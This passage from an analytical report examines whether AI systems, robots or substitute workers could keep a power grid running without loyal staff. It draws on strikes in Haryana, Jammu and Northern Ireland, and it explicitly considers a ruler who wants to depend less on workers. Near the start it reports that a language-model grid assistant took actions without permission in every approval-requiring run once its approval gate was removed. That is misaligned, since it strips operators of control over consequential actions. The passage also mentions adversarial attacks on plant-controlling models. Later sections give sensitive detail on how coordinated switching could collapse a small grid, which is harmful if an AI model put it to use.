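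Language models can call existing engineering software instead of learning to control the grid themselves. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) connected several models to programs that calculate power flows and simulate equipment failures, and every model tested produced correct solutions on standard test grids. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that finds and fixes grid problems by itself, but presents it as an exploration rather than as ready for use.

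*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested a control-room assistant on a computer model of the Greek transmission grid that uses operational measurements. Over 590 runs, the assistant chose the right tool 96.5 percent of the time and completed 93.7 percent of its tasks. Separate software blocked any action with outside effects until an operator approved it. With this software removed, the same language model acted without permission in all 45 runs that required approval.

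A 6 percent failure rate may be acceptable for an assistant whose work an operator checks, but it is far too high for a dispatcher's replacement. The rate could fall quickly as models improve, and it may overstate the errors in routine work because the benchmark includes deliberate attempts to mislead the assistant. Such attempts would still be a serious concern for a government that expects sabotage. Mylonas and colleagues cite another test, in which researchers attacked language models running a simulated nuclear plant and found that added safeguards helped some models more than others. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, also warns of system-wide failures when language models become part of critical grid functions.

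All of these experiments used simulated grids, so they are weak evidence of how well AI would control real breakers. The approval step would also keep a ruler dependent on dispatchers. Removing it would reduce that dependence but leave nobody to stop a bad command.

### Power plants with and without people on site

At many hydroelectric stations, an operator in a distant control center can start a generator by opening the gates that let water into the turbine. Automatic equipment then matches the generator to the grid's frequency and connects it. Solar farms and batteries are simpler because they have no turbine to start. Their inverters, the electronics that turn direct current into alternating current, can follow instructions sent over a communications network.

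After a single command, a gas turbine's control system can run the whole start-up sequence, from spinning the shaft to lighting the fuel and connecting to the grid. Companies can therefore run some small gas plants remotely, especially those that operate only when demand is high. Larger plants that also use the turbine's waste heat to make steam usually have a crew, since the boilers, pumps and water treatment need attention.

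Coal plants need more people because they handle solid fuel. Conveyors jam, mills wear out, ash builds up and boiler tubes leak. Control room systems can detect many of these problems, but someone has to clear a jammed conveyor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that operators may also walk around the plant to check equipment.

Nuclear plants have automatic systems that can shut down the reactor within seconds, but the law still requires people to run them. In the United States, only licensed operators may control equipment that affects a reactor's power, and they must pass annual and other periodic exams to keep their licenses. They also direct maintenance and testing. A government that controls the regulator could relax these rules, but the physical risk would remain. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the staff can't just turn the plant off and leave.

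Remote control also doesn't protect a plant from the weather. During the February 2021 storm, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central United States had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts, according to FERC and NERC. Ice disabled wind turbines, which normally run unattended, and freezing equipment stopped gas plants. Texas regulators then ordered plant owners to install wind breaks, inspect insulation, and maintain and test their freeze protection every month from November through March. Most of that work is done at the plant, so a remotely run plant still needs technicians who will travel to it.

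### The official employment forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in these jobs to change slowly. Between 2025 and 2035, it projects that the number of power plant operators will fall 5 percent, to 28,300, and the number of nuclear reactor operators 6 percent, to 4,900. It projects a 1 percent rise in dispatchers, to 8,700, and 3 percent growth in total US employment.

Automation accounts for only part of the fall in the number of plant operators. The bureau expects modernized control rooms to take over some of their tasks, but it also expects individual plants to generate more electricity and some kinds of generation to decline. It thinks that software can do some dispatching work, such as rerouting power during an outage, but that the grid's complexity will still require people.

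This forecast is reasonable if utilities keep adopting automation at roughly their usual pace. They have little financial reason to replace dispatchers quickly. At the median wage of $106,730, all 8,600 dispatchers earn about $920 million a year, which is small compared with the damage from one large blackout. A utility that replaced its dispatchers would save relatively little and take the blame if the software failed.

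A ruler who doubted the dispatchers' loyalty would have a stronger motive to automate, and might accept more blackouts in order to need fewer dispatchers. Better AI could also make the forecast too high, particularly for dispatchers, since they work mostly on screens and by phone. Even so, a government would probably start by cutting the number of operators on each shift. If software let New York's control room run with four operators instead of seven, then at five people per desk it would need a staff of about 20 instead of 35. Finding 20 loyal and qualified people is much easier than running the grid with none.

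## Can robots repair lines and substations?

Robots can already do much of the routine inspection of substations, and some can work on live power lines while a worker steers them from the ground. There is little public evidence that any robot can find and repair storm damage without people. Robots will therefore probably take over inspection well before they take over the repairs that an automated security force would need after a storm.

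### Inspection

Inspection is the easiest field work to automate. A robot has to follow a route, point a camera at the right gauge or transformer, and recognize an abnormal reading or a hot spot. It rarely touches anything, and it can usually repeat a reading it missed. Drones do similar work along power lines, photographing insulators and using thermal cameras to find overheating joints.

Utilities have used such robots for years. In a 2020 report, CIGRE, the International Council on Large Electric Systems, counted more than 1,000 outdoor patrol robots in full operation worldwide, according to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026). A subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid has agreed to supply robot dogs to inspect remote substations in Chile, with the first due by the end of 2026 (VnEconomy, 2026).

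China Southern Power Grid claims that humanoid and four-legged robots have replaced over 80 percent of repetitive manual inspection in Huangpu, a district of Guangzhou, and that they recognize faults with over 90 percent accuracy. The business news outlet Yicai cites these figures from company material, and 林 (2026), in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远*, reports no outside test of them.

Even if the 80 percent figure is right, it applies to one task, not whole jobs. If a crew spends a quarter of its time on repetitive inspection, the robots free up a fifth of its hours. People still have to fix whatever the robots find, and better inspection could increase repair work for a while by finding defects that the old rounds missed.

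### Routine switching

Robots would be useful mainly for older switches that someone has to operate by hand because the control room can't do it remotely. The robot has to pick out the right switch from a row of similar ones, work the handle with enough force without touching the switch beside it, and check that the mechanism moved. A mistake could cut off customers or put power back on a line where a crew is working.

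Liu and colleagues at three US universities tested this with a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the robot's arms in front of two unenergized wall-mounted switches. The researchers marked the switches in the image from the robot's head camera, and software kept the tool at least 5 centimeters from the switch the operator had not chosen. In each of 12 rounds, the operator tried to work the chosen switch and then deliberately moved the tool toward the other one.

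The robot operated the chosen switch in 10 rounds and never operated the wrong one. The two failures came when the operator changed the target to the other switch, which the arm couldn't properly reach from where the robot stood. In another round, the software froze the arm for 61 seconds, until the operator told it to withdraw. The test provides more independent evidence than a utility's press release, but it was small, and a person made all the important decisions.

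Some robots have done parts of this work without an operator. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier robot that attached and removed grounding rods in 19 of 20 trials. A reliable version could remove one of the main reasons for sending a person to the line. But one failure in 20 is far too many for a connection that protects a repair crew from electrocution.

At a training base in Dongguan in autumn 2026, China Southern Power Grid held a contest that required robots to work autonomously from start to finish. Of the 93 teams that entered, 15 qualified for the practical round (朱, 2026, *2026年电力具身智能应用大赛复赛在东莞开赛*). Their robots had to inspect substation equipment, carry out an emergency shutdown and test for voltage before a meter replacement.

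Many teams failed at the cabinet door, as 林 (2026) reported in *机器人投入电力现场*. Liang Shouyu, who heads the company's AI research center, blamed poor decision-making over long tasks. He said many robot demonstrations follow preprogrammed movements, whereas a substation robot has to plan its route, open the cabinet, follow the switching procedure, close it and return. His center designed the contest's tasks and scoring, so the contest wasn't fully independent. But the company is promoting these robots and had little reason to exaggerate their failures.

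A simple calculation shows why long tasks are so hard. If each step is equally reliable and the robot can't recover from a failed step, then:

chance of finishing the task = (chance of completing one step) ^ (number of steps)

A robot that completes each step 95 percent of the time would finish a ten-step task only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 90 percent of the time. It would need about 99.9 percent per step to finish 99 percent of the time. Robots can sometimes retry a failed step, which improves the odds, but retrying doesn't help if the first attempt opened the wrong switch.

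Several teams said in *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操* (林, 2026) that their laboratories had ideal floors and equipment in known positions, but that at the contest site their robots had to adapt as they went.

### Planned live-line work

Crews do some repairs and connections on live lines so that customers don't lose power. A robot doing this work has to handle stiff wire that moves in the wind at the top of a pole. It needs good insulation and fine control of force, because a tool that bridges two wires can cause a short circuit. But the work needs little improvisation, because the crew can choose a dry day, look at the pole beforehand and bring the right parts.

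China's State Grid uses a two-armed robot to work on power lines in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang. *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes its first practical use in early 2026, on a 10-kilovolt line in the city of Qitaihe. Workers steer the robot from the ground with a tablet. It can connect new lines, trim branches and replace surge arresters, which protect equipment from voltage spikes. According to State Grid, nine power units in the province use such machines.

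Another State Grid company used robots to install bird repellents on two poles near a substation in Ningdong. According to State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company's *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (2026), an insulated bucket truck lifted the robot into position, and its arms gripped, positioned and attached the devices by themselves while operators controlled the process remotely. In November, Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) reported similar work on another 10-kilovolt line, with "millimeter-level accuracy."

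All three accounts come from the grid company or state media. They are good evidence that robots can do certain jobs on medium-voltage lines, but they don't include failure rates or the number of jobs that a human crew had to finish. This makes it hard to tell how much of the work a utility could hand over to robots.

### Storm and fault repair

After a storm, a crew often doesn't know what has broken until it arrives. A tree may have fallen across the wires, or a pole may have snapped and blocked the road. The workers have to judge what is still live and what might fall, clear the debris, put up a new pole that can weigh more than half a tonne, and pull the wire back to the right tension. Trucks and cranes already do the heavy lifting, but people decide what to do and change the plan when a bolt has rusted solid or a spare part doesn't fit.

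In September 2026, 林 described live-line work, complex repair and sudden faults as the dividing line for robots on the grid. These jobs require a robot to control its force precisely, coordinate its whole body and handle surprises by itself, often amid strong electrical interference. One wrong movement can damage equipment or injure someone. Live-line work still belongs on this list because workers steer the Heilongjiang robot.

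Wang Yongli of North China Electric Power University told Yicai that he expects robots to take over repetitive and dangerous work first, and complex and critical work later. Storm repair is both dangerous and complex, so it could fall into either group. Robots could plausibly start with parts of it, such as surveying the damage, while people do the rest.

A firefighting contest in Beijing in August gives some idea of how humanoid robots cope outdoors. The robots had 30 minutes to identify hazardous materials, close three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Three of the 12 teams competing on August 16 finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). Rain and changing light caused trouble, and one of the robots that finished needed two attempts to aim its extinguisher.

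The contest is only a rough stand-in for power-line repair. A purpose-built machine on a truck might do better than a humanoid, and the contest's results could soon be out of date. But closing a valve in the rain is much easier than rebuilding a broken line, and most teams could not complete even the simpler set of tasks.

### State Grid's plan for 8,500 robots

State Grid planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion), according to *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* (Li, 2026), published in April by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Jiemian had seen an internal company document, according to *China plans to invest billions on a robot army* (Yang, 2026). The average prices in the table are each budget divided by the number of machines.

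| Type | Number | Budget (yuan) | Average price (yuan) | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dogs | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Inspecting substations and lines |
| Two-armed robots | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Operating equipment, responding to faults |
| Humanoids | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5,000,000 | Live-line work |

The plan sets aside the other 1 billion yuan for research and training. Nearly 60 percent of the machines are robot dogs, which makes sense if inspection is the easiest work to automate. But China has roughly 100,000 substations, so the 5,000 dogs would be one for every 20. The 500 humanoids would average about 19 for each of the 26 provincial-level regions State Grid serves.

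Li estimates that a human inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year. At the average price, a robot dog that replaced one inspector would pay for itself in about a year, not counting upkeep. A humanoid costs as much as employing one inspector for nearly 17 years, so State Grid would have to justify buying it by greater safety or fewer power cuts. A government that distrusted its lineworkers might still buy humanoids if they could do the work.

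It is unclear how many of the robots State Grid has bought. The plan called for large purchases in the third quarter, but on November 6 林 still described them as planned. People in the industry said that power-sector robots were still in small trials and several years from large-scale use. VnEconomy reported that State Grid had not answered the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

Other deals show that the industry is active, but not that the plan is on schedule. State Grid signed a 1-billion-yuan framework agreement with Deep Robotics in 2023, covering more than 1,000 substations, and Li reports that over 600 deployment projects had followed by 2025. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Partners with Shenhao Technology* (2026) reports that the robot maker UBTECH and the grid supplier Shenhao agreed in July 2026 to work together on grid maintenance, though the agreement was not itself a delivery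 of robots.

State Grid's plan also aims for robot "penetration" above 80 percent in key regions by 2027, with robots handling most high-risk tasks. That might be achievable for inspection, but it looks very optimistic for repairs, because robots were still struggling with cabinet doors in late 2026.

### Do the robots replace workers or move them to the ground?

In Heilongjiang, the robot lets the lineworker work from the ground instead of the top of the pole. In Ningdong, staff checked the robot, its insulation and its tools before the job, ground personnel directed the lift, and operators controlled the work. Neither account gives the size of the crew, but nothing suggests that it was much smaller than an ordinary one. The robots could not do this work without these workers.

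Having workers steer robots from off the pole could change how much a government depends on experienced lineworkers. Steering a robot with a tablet takes less strength than working on a pole, and new operators might learn it faster. If the radio link were good enough, one operator could work on several sites in turn without traveling between them. But someone would still have to bring the robot to the pole and know whether the finished connection was safe.

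Liang doesn't think people can remotely back up a fleet of hundreds or thousands of robots, so he thinks the robots will need to handle problems almost as well as a person could. He is thinking particularly of unstaffed, remote substations, where a robot would have to recharge itself and get up after a fall. Until robots can do this reliably, a utility that buys more of them will also need more people to supervise and rescue them.

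Robots also need technicians to replace worn joints and batteries, test insulation and update software. State Grid's plan includes 200 million yuan for training staff, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家電網據報已內部印發具身智能發展規劃，年內總投資約68億* (2026). If one technician could look after 20 robots, a ratio assumed only for illustration, 8,500 robots would need about 425 technicians. This small workforce would have to be spread across China, and if they went on strike, the robots would gradually go out of service.

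Robots might eventually repair each other, but opening a casing and replacing a joint takes the same fine manipulation that is still difficult for them. They would also need spare parts from outside the power company. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, China's humanoid robot industry depends on AI chips and software from the US company Nvidia, although the industry is quickly moving more of its hardware production to China. A government cut off from those chips could keep its existing robots running for a while, but it would have trouble replacing them or adding more.

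## How quickly does supply fail when energy workers stop?

How quickly supply fails depends on what workers do before they leave. If they just stay at home, most customers still have electricity the next day, and outages build up over weeks as equipment breaks. If they switch off feeders before leaving, whole towns can lose power within minutes. In October 2026, electricity workers in the Indian state of Haryana refused to make repairs and, according to officials, also switched off feeders. Electricity use in some districts fell by more than 90 percent in a day.

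### Leaving, refusing repairs and switching off

Supply doesn't necessarily fail as soon as workers walk out, because a healthy feeder can run unattended and the automatic equipment keeps working. But if a feeder trips and autoreclosing doesn't restore it, it stays dead until somebody closes the breaker. With nobody at the control room or substation, an outage that would normally last a few minutes can last for days.

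Supply fails more slowly if workers stay at their posts and refuse only to make repairs than if they all walk out. Dispatchers can still close a tripped breaker or supply part of a neighborhood from another line, so only customers who depend on broken equipment lose power for long.

Switching off a feeder cuts the power at once. Someone with access to the substation can easily restore it by closing the breaker, if they are willing, whereas a broken cable can take hours to repair even with a willing crew. A quick recovery therefore suggests that nothing was broken. But it doesn't prove that a striker switched the feeder off, because the feeder may have tripped automatically and stayed off until someone reset it.

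### The Haryana strike

On October 19, 2026, Haryana's electricity regulator licensed a private company, Eleven Power, to distribute electricity in the districts of Gurugram and Nuh, alongside the state-owned utility. Four unions saw this as a step toward privatization and called a 72-hour strike from 10 p.m. on October 21. About 40,000 employees and engineers joined, according to The Tribune. Jagran's *हरियाणा में 45 घंटे के ब्लैकआउट का अंत* (2026) reports that the unions ended the strike around 7:30 p.m. on October 23, after about 45 hours.

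Most of the strikers worked in transmission and distribution rather than generation. In Hindustan Times' *Residents block roads as power strike leaves large parts of Gurugram*, a union leader claimed that 94 percent of staff at the southern distribution utility had joined, 90 percent at the northern one and 96 percent at the transmission company, but only 29 percent at the generation company. Unions have reason to exaggerate turnout, but The Tribune's *95% power workers protest in Panipat, Sonepat* gives a similar figure for the Panipat district, where 1,307 of 1,452 employees were on strike. An association of generation engineers supported the strikers' cause but kept working to keep the plants running.

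Hindustan Times' *Haryana’s average power load drops by 3,000MW amid strike* reports how far load, the amount of electricity that customers were drawing, fell by the first day:

| Area | Wednesday, October 21 (MW) | Thursday, October 22 (MW) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 8,255 | 5,300 | 36% |
| Jind | 425 | 9 | 98% |
| Narnaul | 290 | 11 | 96% |
| Nuh | 189 | 17 | 91% |
| Fatehabad | 358 | 78 | 78% |
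| Sirsa | 254 | 91 | 64% |
| Ambala | 104 | 71 | 32% |
| Kurukshetra | 73 | 57 | 22% |

By Friday the state's load had fallen to 4,772 megawatts, 42 percent below Wednesday evening's. Some of this fall came from factories that had stopped production, so it overstates how many customers lost power. Many of them had stopped because their own feeders were off, but others may have closed as a precaution or for lack of supplies.

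The power plants had electricity to spare. The Tribune's *Outages spark protests across Haryana* reports that operators at the Panipat coal plant shut down two units, with a combined capacity of 460 megawatts, because demand was too low. The grid kept running for the whole strike, although unions claimed that nearly all transmission staff were absent. That fits the idea that a grid can run for a while with few workers in good conditions. But the strike lasted only 45 hours, and the rest of India's national grid helped Haryana balance supply and demand.

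Police in the town of Loharu also lost power and did routine work at their station by the light of their phones, according to Hindustan Times' *Prolonged outages hit consumers across Haryana on Day 2 of strike*. A resident near Gurugram said mobile coverage had become erratic because the phone towers' backup power was running out.

### How much of the blackout was deliberate?

Some of the outages came from faults that nobody repaired. In Garhi Harsaru, on the edge of Gurugram, a resident said that the power had failed at about 6 p.m. on Wednesday, four hours before the strike began, and that staff then refused to deal with it. He estimated that almost 50,000 people there and nearby were affected. Officials told Hindustan Times that a fault in a main cable from the Palam Vihar substation had cut power to three sectors of the city for about 26 hours (*Haryana unions call off 3-day strike after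 power cuts in Gurugram*).

A residents' leader in the Hari Nagar neighborhood alleged that employees had disconnected the supply on Wednesday night, then locked their office and left. On Thursday evening, residents went to a state minister's home to complain, and the power came back within 30 minutes. A crew could hardly have found and repaired a broken cable that quickly, so somebody probably closed a switch. In Bhiwani, officials visited substations and switched feeders back on. In Rewari, police helped officials restore more than 20 feeders supplying over 100 villages.

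The unions had openly said they would not repair breakdowns. One union leader, quoted in Business Today's *Blackouts hit Haryana*, said staff would do no work and the government could make other arrangements if the supply failed, but he didn't say they would turn it off. The allegation that strikers had done so came from residents and from officials, most of them unnamed, who had an interest in blaming the strikers. Police opened cases over cables that strikers had allegedly damaged in the Sonepat district, but damaging cables is different from switching off the supply.

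The load figures provide some independent support for the allegation. Ordinary faults, each striking one feeder at random, could have cut Jind's load by 98 percent in a day only if the average feeder broke down about every six hours. No utility could run a network that failed that often, even with all its crews at work. A fault on a larger line could have cut off many feeders together, and idle factories would have lowered the load further. But several districts lost nearly all their load on the same day, and deliberate switching seems the most likely explanation. The substations' switching records would confirm it or rule it out.

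Feeder counts from Sirsa suggest a more gradual failure, but they are weak evidence of how fast faults accumulate. On Thursday an official there told Hindustan Times (*Outages across Haryana as power staff begin 3-day strike*) that about 30 of the district's 900 feeders were out and that staff from other departments were helping. On Friday nearly 100 were out. But the district's load had already fallen by 64 percent on Thursday, which the loss of 3 percent of feeders could hardly explain. The official may have counted early in the day or left out feeders that had lost supply from higher up the grid, and rice mills and factories may have stopped work.

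Switching off many feeders at once could do far more damage than switching them off over several hours, because the generators would suddenly produce more power than customers were using. The grid's frequency would then rise, at a rate given by the same formula that describes its fall during a shortage. Suppose a separate grid of Haryana's size had 8,255 megawatts of generators running, with enough energy in their rotating parts to supply full output for four seconds (33,020 megawatt-seconds). If strikers cut 3,000 megawatts of load at once, the frequency would start rising from 50 Hz at a rate of 50 × 3,000 ÷ (2 × 33,020), or about 2.3 Hz per second. Generators might disconnect to protect themselves before their governors could reduce the output enough, and the grid could collapse within seconds.

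On a national grid with 200,000 megawatts of similar generators running, the same cut would raise the frequency by less than 0.1 Hz per second. A small or isolated grid is therefore much more vulnerable to strikers who coordinate their switching.

### One city, two sets of repair crews

The strike in Gurugram came close to a natural experiment on the value of repair crews. The southern distribution utility, Dakshin Haryana Bijli Vitran Nigam (DHBVN), divides its network there into two areas called circles. Circle-1 has 519 of the 1,228 feeders and covers the old city, the Dwarka Expressway and Manesar. Its field crews were contract workers or regular employees who had joined the strike. In Circle-2, DHBVN pays a private firm to do the repairs, and the firm's employees kept working.

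Several localities in Gurugram had outages of nearly 40 hours. Circle-1 received more than 5,100 complaints on Thursday, over seven times its daily average, according to Hindustan Times' *Gurugram power crisis*. A senior DHBVN official said Circle-2 had no outages of similar severity.

The two circles make a useful comparison because they belong to one utility in one city and went through the same dispute on the same days in much the same weather. Old Gurugram's equipment may be worse than Circle-2's, but that alone would not explain why complaints in Circle-1 rose to seven times its own average. The obvious remaining difference is whether the repair crews came to work.

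The alleged switching-off makes the result harder to interpret. A strike doesn't make equipment break more often, so Circle-1 should have had roughly its usual number of new faults on the first day. Complaints could have multiplied because people whose power stayed off kept calling, or because strikers switched off feeders that each supplied thousands of people, as officials alleged. If strikers did this mainly in Circle-1, the gap between the circles exaggerates the effect of missing repair crews.

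Circle-2's crews may also have switched feeders back on after strikers turned them off. In that case the crews did matter, but for a different reason. To separate these effects, an investigator would need to know when each feeder went off, whether it had a fault, and how it was restored.

The complaint figures are also rough. For the first 12 hours of the strike in Gurugram, The Tribune reports over 3,000 complaints and Business Today over 5,500. Residents said that complaint centers had stopped responding, so many calls may never have been counted. For Circle-2, there is only the official's description, which gives no number. The evidence is still enough to show that severe outages in Gurugram did not occur where repair crews were working, and that a government can limit a strike's reach by dividing the work between employers.

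### Chandigarh in 2022 and Haryana in 2018

Strikers in Chandigarh, Haryana's capital, had faced similar accusations four years earlier. Electricity workers there called a three-day strike from February 22, 2022, also against privatization. An official spokesperson quoted in Hindustan Times' *Chandigarh admn to punish employees involved in power disruption* said power failed at two hospitals and in several main areas of the city around midnight, as the strike was starting. Ordinary faults would rarely begin together just as a strike starts. Hundreds of thousands of residents went without electricity and water for nearly two days.

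Officials first said that 147 employees had played a role in the disruption. They later told a court about disciplinary proceedings against 143 employees who had missed a deadline to return to work, and a police case against eight people. Hindustan Times' *Power disruption* reports that police were still examining camera footage from substations for signs of sabotage. Far fewer than 147 people may therefore have switched anything off. Very few people can cause such a disruption, provided they can get into the right substations.

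A strike by junior engineers in Haryana in September 2018 had much milder effects. The state's roughly 2,000 junior engineers, whose duties included transformer repairs, stopped work for two days, and the utility DHBVN gave their tasks to lineworkers, according to Hindustan Times' *JEs call off strike, say they will not check power theft* (2018). Everyday supply and maintenance suffered, and one Gurugram resident had been waiting since Sunday for a transformer repair, but the report describes no general blackout. One occupation can stop work for a few days without much effect if its colleagues are willing to cover for it.

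### Why the Haryana strike ended so soon

The government gave in less than two days into the strike. It agreed to use its legal power to direct the regulator on policy, and on October 28 the regulator put the license on hold. Eleven Power appealed, and the tribunal has postponed the case to December 14, according to Hindustan Times' *Haryana parallel power distribution licence*.

This concession is limited evidence of the workers' power, because the government had opposed the license from the start and was already planning to challenge it, so it gave up little by conceding. A ruler facing a demand to step down would have much more reason to hold out.

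Residents also put pressure on both sides by blocking roads and surrounding power installations. In parts of old Gurugram, employees restored power after police warned them they could face legal action if the protests turned violent. A government might use such threats to restore power to selected places even if most workers stayed out, though threats work better on someone who can close a switch than on a crew that has to rebuild a line.

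### What happens if nobody repairs anything?

The Haryana strike was too short to show what happens when repairs stop for weeks, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose each feeder breaks down once every 60 days on average, at a random time, and then stays dead. Each day, about one in 60 of the feeders still working will fail. The number of working feeders therefore shrinks by the same proportion every day, which gives:

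share of feeders without power after t days = 1 − e^(−t/60)

The constant e is about 2.718. The 60-day interval is an assumption, and the real one can differ a lot between a long rural line among trees and a buried city cable. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Days without repairs | One fault every 20 days | One fault every 60 days | One fault every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
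| 2 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| 7 | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| 30 | 78% | 39% | 15% |
| 90 | 99% | 78% | 39% |

If each feeder had one fault every 60 days, Circle-1 would have lost about 16 of its 519 feeders during the 45-hour strike. At one fault every 20 days, it would have lost about 47. Sirsa's count of nearly 100 dead feeders out of 900 on the second day is close to the 20-day proportion, but strikers may have switched some of those feeders off.

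The model leaves out several things that would make supply fail faster. A storm can break dozens of feeders in one night, and a fault on a larger line or in a substation can cut off many undamaged feeders. A live feeder can also supply too little voltage to be of much use. After power returned in parts of Gurugram, some residents had voltage too low to run water pumps, according to Hindustan Times' *Power restored in many parts of Gurugram after strike over private licence*.

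Other omitted factors would slow the failure. Some faults clear by themselves, and a control room that still has staff can sometimes supply customers by another route. Some feeders are also more fragile than others, so the weak ones fail first and leave the sturdier ones running. Suppose half of them break down every 40 days on average and the other half every 120 days. The network starts with the same fault rate as in the 60-day case, but after 90 days 71 percent of the feeders are dead instead of 78 percent.

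The most important assumption is that nobody makes repairs. With one fault per feeder every 60 days, Circle-1 would have only eight or nine feeder faults a day. If the remaining crews could repair half that many each day, about 20 percent of the feeders would be dead after 30 days instead of 39 percent, and the share would eventually level off at 50 percent. A government could also send its crews first to the feeders it cares about most, so it would need far fewer loyal lineworkers to protect its own sites than to keep a city supplied.

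But most repair work is on equipment smaller than feeders. Circle-1 normally receives roughly 700 complaints a day, far more than nine feeder faults would probably produce. Many of these complaints probably concern a single street transformer or the wire to one building. The model does not include these smaller faults, but any of them could cut off a drone dock while the feeder outside is still live.

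An automated security force can also fail faster than the feeders do, because its equipment works together. If a drone's dock, its radio mast and the street cameras that guide it are on three different feeders, the drone needs all three to work. In the 60-day case, without backup power, the chance that all three still work after t days is e^(−3t/60). That is 86 percent after three days and 22 percent after 30, when 61 percent of all feeders would still be working.

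## Can soldiers or other substitutes run the power system?

Substitute staff can often switch feeders back on within a day or two. Running large power stations is much harder, and British officials concluded in the 1970s that soldiers could not do it without the stations' own managers. Threats can keep some energy workers working, but most of the licensed reactor operators at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine left despite an armed occupation.

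### Army engineers in Jammu and Kashmir

About 20,000 employees of the electricity department in Jammu and Kashmir, a territory in northern India, stopped work at midnight on December 17, 2021. They opposed a planned joint venture between the territory's transmission company and Powergrid, which India's central government owns. They also wanted their salaries on time and permanent jobs for daily-wage workers. Nobody would repair feeders or grid stations during the "pen and tool down" strike, according to The Quint. The strikers exempted lines that supplied hospitals, according to The Federal's *J&K ropes in Army as power dept strike plunges region in darkness* (2021).

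Accounts of the damage differ. In The Quint's *J&K Power Dept Employees' Strike*, India's power minister said the strike had affected only 15 to 20 percent of the feeders in Jammu, one of the territory's two main regions, and that there was no blackout. The Logical Indian (2021) reported disruption across nearly a third of Jammu, and The Federal described total blackouts in many areas. The minister had reason to play down the strike, but even if his figure was accurate, it could understate the problem because it left out Kashmir and counted only feeders, not the smaller faults beyond them.

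By Sunday, a senior official had asked the Ministry of Defence for soldiers to run critical electricity stations and water supplies. Army engineers and staff from Powergrid and the state hydropower company NHPC went to power stations and grid sites. On Monday, the government also brought in teachers and students from electrical courses at trade schools, according to Daily Excelsior's *Agreement reached between Admn, Unions at midnight*.

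The soldiers and company staff claimed that by 7:30 p.m. on Monday they had restored 132 of the 153 failed feeders in Jammu, or 86 percent. They had started the previous night, so they averaged about one feeder every ten minutes. Several teams were working at once, but at that pace most of the feeders probably needed only switching or a small repair. The territory's lieutenant governor said that authorities had restored power to 60 percent of the affected areas on Monday (Scroll.in's *J&K power department employees call off strike* (2021)). Both figures could be right if faults in street transformers and local wires caused many of the remaining outages.

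That same night, the government put the joint venture on hold and accepted all four of the employees' main demands in writing. By Tuesday evening, almost all areas had power again, according to an engineers' federation quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Power restored to all areas*. The federation had supported the strike, but NDTV also reported that the returning employees had restored supply in most of the territory.

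The government gave in just as its substitutes were claiming success, perhaps because postponing a joint venture was a fairly small concession and the coldest weeks of the Kashmiri winter were about to begin. Officials may also have doubted that a borrowed workforce could keep up with new faults for weeks.

Army engineers helped again during the strike in Chandigarh two months later. They and the city administration restored six feeders on Tuesday night, and 80 percent of the area had power by Wednesday noon, according to ZEE5's *Protesting Chandigarh power dept employees call off strike*. The union signed an agreement that evening (The Tribune's *Strike ends, blackout over, people’s ordeal too in Chandigarh*). The administration credited both the army and returning employees, so how much the soldiers did is unclear. In both strikes, the substitutes worked mainly on the local grid, while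 power kept arriving from plants elsewhere in India.

### Northern Ireland's power stations

In Northern Ireland in 1974, the strikers controlled the power stations. The Ulster Workers' Council was a group of loyalist trade unionists, paramilitaries and politicians, mostly Protestants who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. It called a general strike to bring down a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Power cuts began at 7 a.m. on May 15, and several factories had closed by lunchtime, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers’ Council strike*.

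The authorities had an emergency plan, which Northern Ireland's Department of Commerce (1974) described in a review after the strike. Soldiers would fill the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs in the power stations, and the middle managers and technical staff would stay on to direct them. The plan allowed seven days to get the soldiers in place because people with the right skills were hard to assemble, according to the historical article *‘We couldn't do a Prague’* (2015). Britain already had 15,000 troops in Northern Ireland, according to the press report *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, but few of them would have known how to run a power station.

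The security forces cut the notice period to 48 hours, but the plan then lost the managers it relied on. When public discussion of using troops began, middle managers at the Belfast and Ballylumford power stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if soldiers moved in.

By May 20, the load had settled at about 40 percent of normal, with rotating power cuts. The next day, the minister of commerce, John Hume, said that the grid was running in two separate parts, either of which could collapse at any moment. He said the western part depended on a single generator with mechanical trouble at the Coolkeeragh power station (Hume 1974).

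About 40 percent of Coolkeeragh's staff, most of them Catholics, were still coming to work. But Hume had heard that Ballylumford would shut down completely if those workers were allowed to continue, according to Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*. Ballylumford was by far the larger station, with just over half of Northern Ireland's generating capacity in a government list from three years later, *Power Stations* (1977). The government therefore gained little from the staff still willing to work at Coolkeeragh.

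The remaining manual workers at Ballylumford walked out at midnight on May 22. The middle managers felt unable to ignore the strikers' call for a complete shutdown, and their superiors struggled to persuade them even to run the machines down without damaging the equipment. The head of the electricity service and its engineering director advised that soldiers working under senior managers would not be enough. Soldiers would also have had to deliver power to customers over a network that was easy to sabotage.

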